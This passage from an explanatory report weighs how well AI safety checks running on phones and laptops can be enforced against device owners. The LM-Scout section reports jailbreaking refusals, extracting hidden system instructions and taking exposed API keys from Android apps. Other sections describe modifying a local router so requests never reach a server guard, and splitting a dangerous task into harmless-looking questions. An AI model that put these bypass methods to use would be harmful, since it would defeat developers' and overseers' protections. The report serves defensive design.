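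The other part of the proposal is pinning, in which the server records a key from one phone at first contact and then accepts only evidence signed with that key. A leak from a different phone then doesn't matter. GrapheneOS's own Auditor app works this way. With the invented numbers above, pinning cuts the yearly risk of a leak that affects a given phone from 63% to at most 0.1%.

Pinning is much better at protecting owners from tampering than at stopping them from cheating, though, because it relies on the first pairing. *How does attestation work*, by the GrapheneOS developers, describes the shared root as providing only weak verification for that pairing. This matters little if an honest owner pairs a new phone and wants to know whether someone tampers with it later. But an owner who plans to cheat can present false evidence at the first pairing, and the server will then pin an untrustworthy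 key.

Google argues for Play Integrity mostly on practical grounds. Its October 2025 post, *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration*, reports that apps using Play Integrity features have 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. But companies that chose the service differ in other ways from those that didn't, so the whole 80% can't be attributed to Play Integrity. For example, MacDonald and Herwig found that 86.0% of banking apps that call Play Integrity also look for signs of rooting, compared with 51.6% of those that don't call it.

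Certification gives developers something to rely on, because a certified phone has passed hundreds of compatibility tests and follows Android's security model. Without it, every bank would have to decide which operating systems to trust. Google also watches for misuse on a scale that a single developer can't, and even the GrapheneOS developers concede that it is quite good at detecting faked device verdicts once many people use them. These benefits don't depend on Google excluding well-secured alternative operating systems. Android Authority (2024) reported that some people at Google were open to certifying such systems, but that too few people used them to make it worthwhile.

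### What attestation can do for an AI check

Play Integrity's verdicts cover the phone's startup and the app as Google Play distributed it, but not any model or adapters the app downloads or creates after installation. A phone can therefore get the strong verdict while running a model that refuses no requests.

An intact app can extend the chain of trust. If the server has verified that the app is genuine, and the app's code checks the model file before loading it, the server has some reason to trust the app's report that it loaded the right model and ran the guard. The report does not show whether the guard's result was correct.

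Attestation can also make records harder to fake. In *Aegon* (2026), AI agents on Android phones produce a receipt each time they access web content, and the phone signs it with a key from its secure hardware. The agent can store receipts while the phone is offline and send them later. A valid signature shows which key signed a receipt, but the agent's own code determines whether every access is recorded. The receipts also don't show what the model wrote about the pages it read.

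Even accurate evidence about a phone limits what its owner can do only if a server withholds something when the check fails. Google's post suggests checking a phone before "generating AI content". This makes sense if a server generates the content, because the server can refuse to produce it. A model that already works offline needs nothing from the server, so its owner can patch out an attestation request just as they could patch out a Secure Boot requirement.

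A company could encrypt the model's weights and send the decryption key only to phones that pass attestation. Someone who passes with false evidence could then keep the weights permanently. Suppose Google revokes a leaked attestation key a week after someone starts using it. If the model runs on a server that requires fresh attestation for every session, the cheater loses access after that week. But a cheater who has downloaded the weights needs the leaked key for only a few minutes to decrypt them, and still has them after Google revokes it.

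Strict rules would also turn away many people who have not modified their phones. When Google added the update requirement to the strong verdict, it estimated that strong responses would fall by about 14.5%. Suppose 14% of a developer's users have unmodified phones without a recent update, and another 1% have modified phones. If all of them fail the strong check, only one in 15 rejected users has a modified phone. The device verdict would suit this developer better, because it excludes phones with a modified operating system but accepts those that are only out of date.

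## Which checks have to run away from the user's device?

A server can refuse a phone based on attestation, but the refusal only matters if the phone's owner needs something from that server. More generally, a client-side restriction binds the owner only if another party controls something the owner needs. EA can enforce its rules because *Battlefield 6* depends on EA's servers, while Denuvo's online check is weaker because the whole game is on the player's computer.

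MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the risk of relying on checks made by the user's app. In one example, an app verifies a customer's password with the server and then sends a request to change the customer's address. The server changes the address without confirming that the password was verified, so someone who alters the app can skip that step. MITRE recommends repeating all of the app's checks on the server.

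Repeating a phone's safety check on a server is enough only if the server also produces the answer or provides something else the owner can't do without. Suppose the phone sends a prompt to a server for approval and then answers it with a local model. The owner can ignore the server's decision as easily as the result of a local check.

### What a company can keep on its server

The clearest case is the check that controls access to a stronger model on a server, because an owner who removes every check from an iPhone still has only the local model. According to Apple (2026), its server model can work with about 32,000 tokens at once, compared with 4,000 to 8,000 for the local one, and can reason at length before it answers.

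A company also has some control when it supplies current data, such as traffic reports or share prices, because any copy the device's owner keeps goes out of date. Schneier recommended in 2000 that publishers sell real-time updates and subscriptions for this reason. But this control does little to prevent harm from information that stays useful, such as instructions for making a poison.

If people need an account to use the service, the company can count their requests and ban those who abuse it. How well this works depends on how hard it is to open another account.

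Payments and messages usually have to pass through someone else's server. A bank can enforce a transfer limit no matter what the owner has done to the assistant that requests the transfer, but it sees little more than an amount and a recipient. If an attacker tricks a phone agent into sending $30 to the wrong person, the transfer may look normal to the bank, so a guard with access to the screen is still useful. Similarly, a messaging company can't read encrypted messages, but it can limit how many someone sends and respond to complaints.

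A company could also keep part of the model, such as its last few layers, on its server so the phone's owner never has a complete copy. The phone would then have to contact the server for every token. If each exchange took a tenth of a second, a 300-token answer would take 30 seconds longer. The owner might also be able to train substitutes for the missing layers, especially if the developer started from a public model. A company that can accept the delay would usually do better to run the whole model on its server.

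### How often do apps leave the rules on the phone?

Many developers who have a server still rely on the app to enforce their rules. *LM-Scout* (Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues, 2025) studied Android apps that use language models, and most of those models run on remote servers. The researchers examined 181 apps by hand and got past at least one restriction in 127 of them, or 70%. The table gives the results for some of the restrictions.

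| Restriction | Apps that had it | Apps where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Payment after a number of free requests | 115 | 95 |
| Maximum length of the user's input | 68 | 63 |
| Maximum length of the answer, set by the app | 13 | 13 |
| Secrecy of instructions that the app adds to the prompt | 24 | 22 |
| Secrecy of instructions that the server adds | 58 | 34 |
| The model's own refusals | 120 | 98 |
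| A separate moderation model | 8 | 4 |

The limit on input length held in the five apps where the server checked it, and failed in the others, which relied on the text box in the app. In the four apps where the moderation model failed, the app received the model's result and decided whether to continue.

Moving instructions to the server helped less. Ibrahim and colleagues still extracted them in 59% of cases, compared with 92% when the app added them. A device's owner can't delete instructions that the server adds, but can still try to get the model to reveal or ignore them. A server-side check therefore needs more than an instruction in the prompt.

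The figure of 127 apps includes failures unrelated to the phone. Ibrahim and colleagues got past the models' own refusals with specially worded prompts, which would also have worked on a website and may work less well on newer models. The results for payments and length limits are better evidence about client-side enforcement. The researchers also skipped some apps with strong protection against tampering, so the study can't show how well that protection works.

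They then built an automated tool and ran it on 2,950 apps. It gained unrestricted access to the language model in 120 of them, or about 4%. This is probably an undercount, because the tool often failed to find the screen where the app used the model. When the researchers looked for that screen by hand in 40 apps, the tool succeeded in 18 more.

In 65 cases, the app's code contained a working API key, a kind of password for a paid service. Anyone who has the key can use the model at the developer's expense, without the app's rules. Ibrahim and colleagues warned the developers, and 16 apps later improved their security. One developer overlooked the warning for months and replied only after an attack cost them money.

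Developers can also expose keys by following official sample code or guidance. All 22 keyboard apps that used one company's toolkit had exposed keys, often because their developers had followed its sample code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google API Keys Quietly Gain Access to Gemini on Android Devices* explains that earlier guidance had described certain Google keys as safe to include in apps, but those keys could later also be used to access Google's Gemini models. In 2026, the security firm CloudSEK found 32 such keys in 22 of the 10,000 apps it scanned. People had installed those 22 apps more than 500 million times.

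### Moving the rules to the server

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend that the app send only the user's request. The developer's server should hold the API key, add the instructions, check the length of the input and set the length of the answer. If free users get only part of an answer, the server should cut it before sending it, because six apps sent the full answer and only hid part of it. They suggest using attestation as well, but not in place of these measures.

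*Secure your prompts and iterate faster with server prompt templates* (2025) describes how developers using Firebase, Google's set of tools for app developers, can store a prompt on Google's servers and let the app fill in only a few blanks. In one example, a story-writing app sends a topic of at most 40 characters. The server checks the length before it puts the prompt together, so altering the app doesn't get around the limit. But the developer has to set a limit for every blank. The example sets none for the story's language, so an altered app could send much longer text there.

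Firebase's security checklist also includes settings that reject any request without a template or from someone who hasn't signed in. Firebase will require all apps using the service to enforce attestation from 2 November 2026.

These measures mostly protect the developer's money and prompts. The default limit is 100 requests a minute for each user, or 144,000 a day. A harmful topic can also fit into 40 characters. A developer who wants to prevent dangerous answers still needs a server-side guard that examines what people ask for and what the model writes.

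### A phone assistant split between the device and a server

Suppose a company builds an assistant that answers ordinary requests on the phone and sends high-risk ones to a server:

1. A small classifier on the phone, the router, labels each request as ordinary or high-risk.
2. The local model answers ordinary requests, and a local guard checks the answers.
3. The app sends high-risk requests to the server, along with proof of the user's account.
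4. The server disregards the phone's label and checks the request with its own guard.
5. If the guard allows the request, a larger model on the server writes an answer. The guard checks that too before the server sends it to the phone.

The phone would handle a request to shorten an email, but a request to find security flaws in a large program would go to the server, because the answer could help either the program's maintainers or someone who wants to attack it.

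| Part | Can the owner change it? | What the owner gains |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Yes | Any request can stay on the phone |
| Local model and guard | Yes | Unchecked answers, within the local model's abilities |
| Text sent to the server | Yes | A chance to find wording that the server's guard misjudges |
| Server's model and guard | No | Nothing |
| Account rules and records | No, but the owner may be able to open another account | A fresh start after a ban |

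The router is the weak point because the device's owner can change it so that a request never reaches the server. If the local model can find security flaws by itself, the owner can use it for that task and avoid the server's checks. The design therefore restrains the owner only if the local model can't do the high-risk tasks.

Existing tools for combining local and server models don't usually divide the work this way. Firebase offers a hybrid mode in which an app tries either the local or the server model first and falls back to the other if the first is unavailable. This makes the app more reliable, but it works best for tasks that both models can do, and for those tasks a device owner who controls the local model can bypass the server's guard.

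The earlier formula for a local guard shows how much a real division of abilities could help. As before, r is the share of harmful requests that a guard catches, and m is the share of harmful requests that come from devices where the local guard is off. Let s be the share of harmful requests that only the server's model can answer. If both guards are equally accurate, and s is the same for modified and unmodified devices, then:

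share of harmful requests blocked = r(1 − m)(1 − s) + rs

With r = 0.95 and m = 0.6, a purely local assistant blocks 38% of harmful requests. If half of all harmful requests need the server's model, the share blocked rises to 0.38 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5, or 66.5%.

The formula doesn't account for an owner who splits a dangerous task into harmless-looking questions, sends them to the server, and uses the unchecked local model to combine the answers. The server's guard may let every question through because each looks harmless on its own. The company is more likely to notice if it keeps records of what each account asks over time, but that is hard to reconcile with privacy.

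### What honest users pay for a server check

The requests a router labels high-risk are often the ones people most want to keep private, such as questions about drugs or self-harm. The router will also send some requests to the server by mistake. If it does this with 4% of requests, someone who makes 50 a day will have two leave their phone unnecessarily. Checking an agent's actions on a server exposes even more. Zhang and colleagues point out that existing cloud guards for phone agents receive every screen, including payments, messages and medical records.

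Anything that depends on the server stops working without a connection. The company could let the phone's own model take over, but if that model could do the high-risk tasks, an owner could avoid the server's guard just by turning off the network.

Running a check in the cloud may add little delay. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a cloud guard took about 0.4 seconds longer per action than their guard on a phone, though a poor connection would increase the difference.

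Someone also has to pay for the server. Apple doesn't charge developers for its server model if their apps have fewer than 2 million downloads, but it limits each user's daily use, which it doesn't do for the local model. 9to5Mac reported in September 2026 that Apple also planned to limit use of Siri AI and other features that rely on server models, and to charge for more access.

### How Private Cloud Compute limits what Apple can see

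A company can promise not to keep the requests that people send to its servers, but users normally have no way to check. Encrypting a request on its way to the server doesn't solve this, because the model needs the readable text. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system, announced in 2024, that is meant to give users better evidence. A request takes this path:

1. The phone receives a list of available servers and checks the attestation of each one.
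2. It accepts a server only if the server's software matches a release recorded in a public log. Apple can't remove an entry from this log without others being able to detect it.
3. The phone encrypts the request so that only the accepted servers can read it.
4. The request passes through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address. It carries a single-use credential that shows it is valid without identifying the user.
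5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data.

Here the phone requires proof from the server, the reverse of Play Integrity and App Attest. Apple also left out the tools that administrators normally use to log in to a running server or record what it does. The phone's owner still can't alter the model or a guard on the server, so Apple keeps control of the checks without giving its staff access to the requests.

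But Apple gives up much of the oversight that other cloud companies have. A guard can block a single request, but Apple's staff can't review one person's requests over several weeks and notice that together they amount to a dangerous project. Apple does count requests against each user's iCloud account, so it can limit how many someone makes. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) also warns that the sparse logs may keep Apple's engineers from noticing when a model starts to perform badly on new kinds of input.

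Users still have to trust Apple and the company that runs the relay. Trail of Bits points out that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, so a phone depends on Apple to certify only genuine servers. Apple tries to make its certification more credible by having an outside observer monitor how it checks new machines. Apple may also take up to 90 days to publish a release's software after the release appears in the log, so phones could send data to a version that no outside researcher has inspected. The relay protects users' identities only if the company that runs it doesn't cooperate with whoever controls Apple's side.

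Flaws in the hardware could also expose requests. Part of Apple's defence is to limit the damage. The phone encrypts each request for only a few servers, and the system that selects them doesn't know who the user is. An attacker who took over one server could read some requests but couldn't easily target a particular user.

In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where it runs on Nvidia and Intel chips. Users now also depend on those companies' hardware, and researchers with physical access had broken Intel's server enclaves the year before. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the design doesn't rely on such enclaves alone. Apple records the machines in a ledger that nobody can rewrite without detection, and it requires proof from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak users' data. It planned to phase in the full protections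 over the summer. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple's own servers would keep running alongside Google's and that an updated security guide was due later in the year.

Google has a similar system called Private AI Compute. An outside auditor checked the design of its first version, and Google planned to let others verify more of it later.

### Which capabilities to ship

Server checks don't apply to a capable model that runs entirely offline. The owner already has everything needed to use it, so safety depends on which capabilities the developer chooses to ship.

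Apple splits its models between devices and servers, apparently because of what its devices can run rather than for safety. Its 2026 family has two models that run locally and three that Apple keeps on servers, including one for creating and editing images and one for complex reasoning and agents that use tools. An owner with full control of an iPhone still can't run the server models on it.

As local models improve, a task that needs a server this year may run on a phone in a year or two. When people compared answers from Apple's newest 3-billion-parameter model with those from its predecessor, they preferred the new model on 45.6% of prompts and the old one on 23.3%. A developer who wants to keep a capability on the server therefore has to make that decision again with each release. Apple also can't make that decision for other developers, because its Core AI framework, described in *What's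 new in AI & machine learning*, lets them run their own models on Apple devices without a server.

Before releasing a local model, a developer should test what it can do with its refusals removed and its guard turned off, because some owners will use it that way. The test should also include the tools and adapters an owner could add. If the results are too dangerous, the developer can ship a weaker model or keep the dangerous capability on a server. Leaving certain material out of the training data may also help, but an owner who has that material might be able to train the model on it later.

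Keeping a capability on a server denies it to some honest users, such as an engineer who has to find a security flaw at a site with no internet connection. It also achieves little if people can already download a free model that does the same thing. But withholding too much is easier to correct than releasing too much, because a company can add a capability to its next local model but can't remove one from copies that people have kept.

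## What do local checks still achieve, and for whom?

A server check can restrain even an owner who fully controls the phone. But most people never try to remove the local checks on their devices, and many couldn't. How much a local check achieves therefore depends on who wants to get past it and what that person can change. The table assumes that the guard is reasonably accurate.

| Person | What the check prevents | What it only slows | What would defeat it |
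|---|---|---|---|
| An owner who wants the check | Harmful content and actions that the guard recognises | The owner's own hasty decisions | A mistake by the guard, or malware that takes over the device |
| An outsider sending harmful content to an unmodified device | Most crude attempts | A sender who keeps trying new versions | A version that the guard misjudges |
| A child on a parent's phone | Turning off or uninstalling the check, if the parent has set up supervision | Opening or sending an image after a warning | Another device, an app without the check, or an adult's account |
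| An employee on a managed laptop | Changing the check or running an unapproved model | Attempts to gain administrator rights | A personal device, or a flaw that gives the employee those rights |
| An owner willing to download a tool | Very little once a working tool is public | Removal, until the tool appears | The tool, or a free model without refusals |
| A skilled owner | Nothing, if the check is only software | Removal, for hours or months, or for years with good secure hardware | Enough time and interest, or a different model |

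### A check that works for its user

SafetyCore's nudity warnings are a local check that serves the phone's user. When someone receives, sends or forwards a picture or video in Google Messages, SafetyCore classifies it on the phone. If the picture seems to contain nudity, the app blurs it and shows a warning, with links to advice and a button for blocking the other person's number. Google acknowledges that the classifier misses some nude images and flags some harmless ones.

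The settings depend on the user's age and on whether a parent supervises the account:

| Account | Default | Who can turn the warnings off | Can the user still view or send the image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Off | The user | Yes |
| Unsupervised teenager (13 to 17) | On | The user | Yes |
| Supervised child | On | A parent, through Google's Family Link app | Yes |

According to Google's *Sensitive content warnings for supervised users*, a supervised child can't uninstall SafetyCore, and the child's phone shows a notification if a parent changes the setting. But the child can still tap "Yes, view" or swipe to send after the warning, so the parent can keep the warning in place but can't use it to block the image.

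Suppose the classifier recognises 90% of unwanted nude images, and recipients open a quarter of the images it blurs. Then 67.5% of all unwanted nude images stay unopened. If an adult chooses to open a blurred image, the warning has still worked, because it was only meant to give them a choice. But it may not protect a child who is being blackmailed, because the blackmailer can tell the child to swipe past it.

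SafetyCore reports nothing to Google, but its arrival on people's phones caused alarm. The Hacker News reported Google's denial that it was searching users' content. The GrapheneOS developers, often severe critics of Google, agreed with the company. They pointed out that sorting messages for the user is very different from looking for illegal content and reporting it. Google also publishes transparency logs so that outsiders can verify its claims about the package.

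The extraction of SafetyCore's classifier in 2025 matters to an owner who wants the warnings only if a sender uses a copy to find images the classifier misses. It doesn't give that owner a reason to turn the warnings off.

### Parents and employers

Parental and workplace controls work because the person using the device doesn't fully control it. A child with a supervised account would need to break the phone's security to remove SafetyCore, and few children can do that. Using a different device is much easier. A child who borrows a parent's phone is usually using an adult's account, where the warnings are off unless the parent has turned them on.

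Employers have more ways to enforce a check. They can deny staff administrator rights and allow only approved programs to run. They can also block a laptop from company email and files if it stops reporting the required settings, so an employee who tampers with it loses access they need for work. These measures can keep nearly all staff from bypassing a safety check on the company's AI assistant.

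However, the employee can go home and ask a different model the same question. The check protects the company's data and reputation quite well, but it does much less to protect the public from an employee who wants to do something dangerous.

### Apple's plan to search photos

In August 2021, Apple announced a local check that would have served people other than the device's owner. iPhones would have searched photos about to be uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage, for known images of child sexual abuse. This is client-side scanning, in which software on a person's device searches their content for material that someone else has specified. The search can happen before encryption hides the content from everyone but the sender and recipient.

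Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, examined the plan in detail. The 14 contributors include Bruce Schneier and Ross Anderson, whose doubts about client software and locked hardware came up earlier. The system was meant to work like this:

1. Child-protection organisations supply perceptual hashes of known abuse images. A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint that stays the same when someone resizes or slightly edits a picture.
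2. Apple adds a hash to its list only if organisations in two different jurisdictions have supplied it, and then sends the list to every phone.
3. The phone compares each photo with the list before uploading it. Cryptography hides the result from the phone, so the owner can't see which photos match.
4. Apple's server can detect the matches only when there are enough of them, and Apple set the threshold at 30.
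5. The server then reveals low-resolution copies of the matching photos and compares them using a second, secret hash. An Apple employee reviews any that still match.

The threshold protects very well against accidental false matches. If a harmless photo had a one-in-a-million chance of matching, someone with 20,000 photos would have a 2% chance of even one false match, and 30 would be practically impossible. But this calculation doesn't cover deliberate false matches. People took about two weeks to recover the hash function from an existing version of iOS, and within 48 hours of its publication, others had made harmless images that matched a chosen target. Apple's secret second hash and human reviewers were meant to catch such images.

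The scanner could also miss images it was meant to find. Abelson and colleagues describe an experiment by Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye in which nearly imperceptible changes let 99.9% of test images get past similar scanners. An owner could avoid Apple's scan even more easily by not using iCloud Photos.

The scan might still have caught some people, because many clearly don't avoid checks that are easy to avoid. Facebook reported more than 20 million suspected cases of abuse material in a single year, although anyone could have avoided its server checks by using another service. Abelson and colleagues point out that nobody publishes proper statistics on what became of such reports, so the number of offenders caught is unknown.

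The more serious objection is that a scanner could look for other things. Antivirus software also searches people's devices, but to protect them. Abelson and colleagues argue that only policy would stop a government from adding pictures of protesters or religious leaders to the list of images the scanner looks for. Owners couldn't check the list, because publishing the original images would be illegal. Requiring two jurisdictions to agree on the list would help, but two governments can cooperate, and the researchers ask what Apple would do with a list from Russia and Belarus.

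One precedent is Green Dam, a filter that China required on new PCs from 2009. China presented it as protection against pornography, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. A bug in the filter let any website take control of a visitor's computer.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It kept a separate feature announced at the same time, which warns children about nude pictures in their messages. Abelson and colleagues had concerns about that feature too, because the original version would have alerted the parents of children under 13, which could reveal a gay child's sexuality before the child was ready. Google's nudity warnings avoid this problem by not reporting what they find to parents.

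### The law planned in the United Kingdom

The British government wants phones and tablets to block nude images unless the user has proved that they are an adult. In June 2026 it asked for this to be done without collecting any data, so the check would not report anyone to the police. But it would also restrict adults who choose not to prove their age.

The government first tried a voluntary approach, though PhoneArena's *Proposal would force Apple and Google to block explicit images* reports that the government had previously considered a mandate. At the time, Apple's filters for teenagers covered its own messaging, video-call and file-sharing features, and older teenagers could click past the warning.

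Some members of the House of Lords wanted a stricter law for everyone. Lord Nash proposed amendments to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill and the Crime and Policing Bill that would give ministers 12 months to require "tamper-proof system software" against child sexual abuse material. The software would have to prevent people from recording, sending or viewing such material on any phone or tablet. In Parallel Parliament's *All 4 Lord Nash contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a collection of his speeches, Lord Nash says that a similar proposal would also apply to private messages and eventually to all devices. Neither amendment seems to have created this duty, since the government was still promising a law in September.

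The government's plan developed quickly during 2026:

- **8 June:** Prime Minister Keir Starmer gave companies three months to act. The UK government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* threatened fines and, as a last resort, criminal liability for executives. The plan covered phones already in use as well as new ones.
- **8 September:** Culture Secretary Lisa Nandy told Parliament that Apple and Google had made significant commitments, including some blocking of nude images instead of blurring. Nandy, in *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, said this still fell short and promised a new law.
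- **9 September:** The UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* set out the principles. It must be "impossible" for anyone under 18 to take, view or send nude images, in any app or with the camera. The filter must be on by default, and only an adult who has proved their age can turn it off.

Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK law for device-level child protections now in the works* that officials had been told to start drafting the bill, but that Nandy gave no timetable. The government says it will reconsider whether a law is needed if companies solve the problem themselves.

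A good reason to prefer blocking to blurring is that a blackmailer can tell a child to ignore a warning, but the child can't take a picture that the camera blocks. The government says that 91% of the reports of online child sexual abuse recorded in 2024 included images that children had made of themselves, often after grooming or coercion. The National Crime Agency supports the plan because it could stop abuse before an image exists.

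Blocking also makes the classifier's mistakes more serious. If it wrongly blocked one harmless photo in 1,000, a teenager who takes 3,000 photos a year would lose about three, possibly including a picture meant for a doctor. If the classifier blurs a photo instead, the user can correct the mistake.

### How could people get around such a law?

Politicians and companies have made strong promises about how well local checks resist tampering. The June announcement quotes the chairman of SafeToNet, which sells a nudity blocker, calling his product "tamperproof", but gives no test results to support this. The security engineer Muffett is sceptical of such mandates in *AND FINALLY*, a blog post about the Lords amendment. He says that India had recently tried to require tamper-proof software, and that the attempt failed and wouldn't have worked anyway.

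Abelson and colleagues say that people can avoid a scanner in one app by switching to another. A scanner in the operating system is harder to avoid, but it can access everything on the phone, so a bug or a change of policy could do more damage. The British government chose the operating system. A minister told the House of Commons that the protections would cover the camera, messaging, search and file sharing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 8th June 2026* (2026).

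On a phone with verified boot, few children could remove an age check from the operating system, so the check could work well without being tamper-proof. It is more likely to fail because the phone has the wrong age on record for the person using it. A phone that an adult has unlocked doesn't block anything, even if a child is holding it. The same could happen if a parent hands an old phone down to a child without changing the recorded age.

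Older phones are another gap. Abelson and colleagues point out that many Android manufacturers stop updating phones they no longer sell. SafetyCore can reach phones running Android 9 or later because Google delivers it separately from the operating system. But blocking the camera and every other app would probably require changes to the operating system itself, which a phone without system updates can't receive.

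Critics also worry that the law would expand. The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images* reports warnings from privacy experts that the plan amounts to scanning on the device. Nudity detection avoids one problem of Apple's plan, because it doesn't need a secret list of illegal images. But once every phone has a mandatory classifier, changing what it blocks would take only an update. Joint recommendations published by the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, already include considering mandatory blocking of abuse material on all devices, not just children's (IWF, 2026).

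### Do small obstacles change what people do?

The UK plan relies heavily on defaults, and there is good evidence that defaults matter. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a US company that began to enrol new employees in its retirement plan automatically. Participation was 86% among these employees, compared with 49% among slightly earlier recruits, who had to sign up themselves. Both groups were free to choose, and only the default differed.

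Safety features on phones have the same problem, since many owners don't know about settings they have to turn on. In a March 2026 debate, Lord Russell said he hadn't known his own iPhone could screen for abuse images until he discussed the Lords amendment with Lord Nash. He complained that people have to find the feature in the parental controls (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

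Warnings also change behaviour, but how much depends on the warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users. Chrome users continued past about a quarter of the warnings for malware and fake websites, but 70% of those for a website's security certificate, which appear more often and are frequently false alarms.

These figures show how much less effective a nudity warning could become if it appeared too often. In the earlier example, the classifier recognised 90% of unwanted images, and recipients opened a quarter of those. If they opened 70% instead, only 27% of unwanted images would stay unopened, down from 67.5%, even though the classifier was just as accurate.

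A local check can also push people towards a safer setting. When EA made Secure Boot a condition of playing the *Battlefield 6* test, the share of players who had it on rose by 30 percentage points. Most of those who turned it on had probably been willing to but had never had a reason.

All of this evidence is about people who were indifferent to the alternative or only mildly interested in it. It supports using local checks against impulsive acts, such as a teenager sending a picture they will regret, or a curious person asking a model something dangerous without planning to use the answer. It has little bearing on someone who is preparing an attack and will spend a weekend looking for another model.

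Friction can therefore keep a check running on nearly every phone and still prevent little serious harm. In terms of the formula for guard models, friction reduces the number of devices where the guard is off much more than it reduces m, the share of harmful requests that come from those devices. If 5% of owners would remove a check with one tap, but only 0.1% would follow a two-hour guide to remove it, the extra difficulty stops 98% of those owners, but the 2% who still remove it are the most determined.

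If a check bothers people who have done nothing wrong, they may look for a tool to get around it and recommend that tool to others. A developer who wants the check to last should therefore try to reduce false alarms as well as make it harder to remove.

### Does AI make checks easier to remove?

Removing a check without a ready-made tool has required rare skills, but AI models can now do some of the work. The most relevant evidence is about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities.

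Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, or turning a software weakness into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks.

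It was less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding weaknesses. The 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. However, CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser.

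None of these tests involved asking a model to remove an AI safety check, so the effect on local checks is inferred. The effect probably differs by kind of device.

A laptop's owner usually already has administrator rights, so they can get around a local check without exploiting a flaw if they understand how the program works. AI coding tools are good at explaining and changing programs, so local checks on laptops are likely to lose much of the protection they got from being hard to understand.

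A phone's owner usually has to get past the manufacturer's security before tampering with a check. Several of the benchmarks test whether a model can turn a description of a known flaw into a working exploit. ExploitGym, for example, includes 898 real flaws, some of them in the Linux kernel, which Android also uses. Better exploit development most threatens old phones that no longer get updates, because they have many known flaws.

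Phones that get regular updates could become harder to break into, because manufacturers can use the same models to find flaws before anyone else does and fix them. Epoch AI concludes that if such models became widely available, developers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. If manufacturers do this for new phones but leave old ones unpatched, the difference in security between them will grow.

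AI could also make frequent updates a weaker defence. Suppose a developer changes its app every 30 days, each change breaks the public tool for removing the check, and the tool's author needs 21 days to repair it. The tool works 30% of the time. If AI help cuts the repair to three days, the tool works 90% of the time. This assumes that owners have to install each update. If the app works offline, they can keep the old version and the old tool.

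For now, the companies behind the strongest models can refuse to help people remove a check, and can close the accounts of those who try. Server checks on a more capable model may therefore help the local check on a phone last longer. But this protection will shrink as open models improve. Epoch AI mentions a claim by the security startup AISLE that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Recognising a flaw that someone has pointed to is much easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't show that small models could find the flaws themselves.

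A developer can measure this risk before release by giving skilled testers the best available AI tools and recording how long they take to remove the check. The developer should repeat the test whenever a much stronger model comes out, because a removal time estimated with older tools may be far too high.
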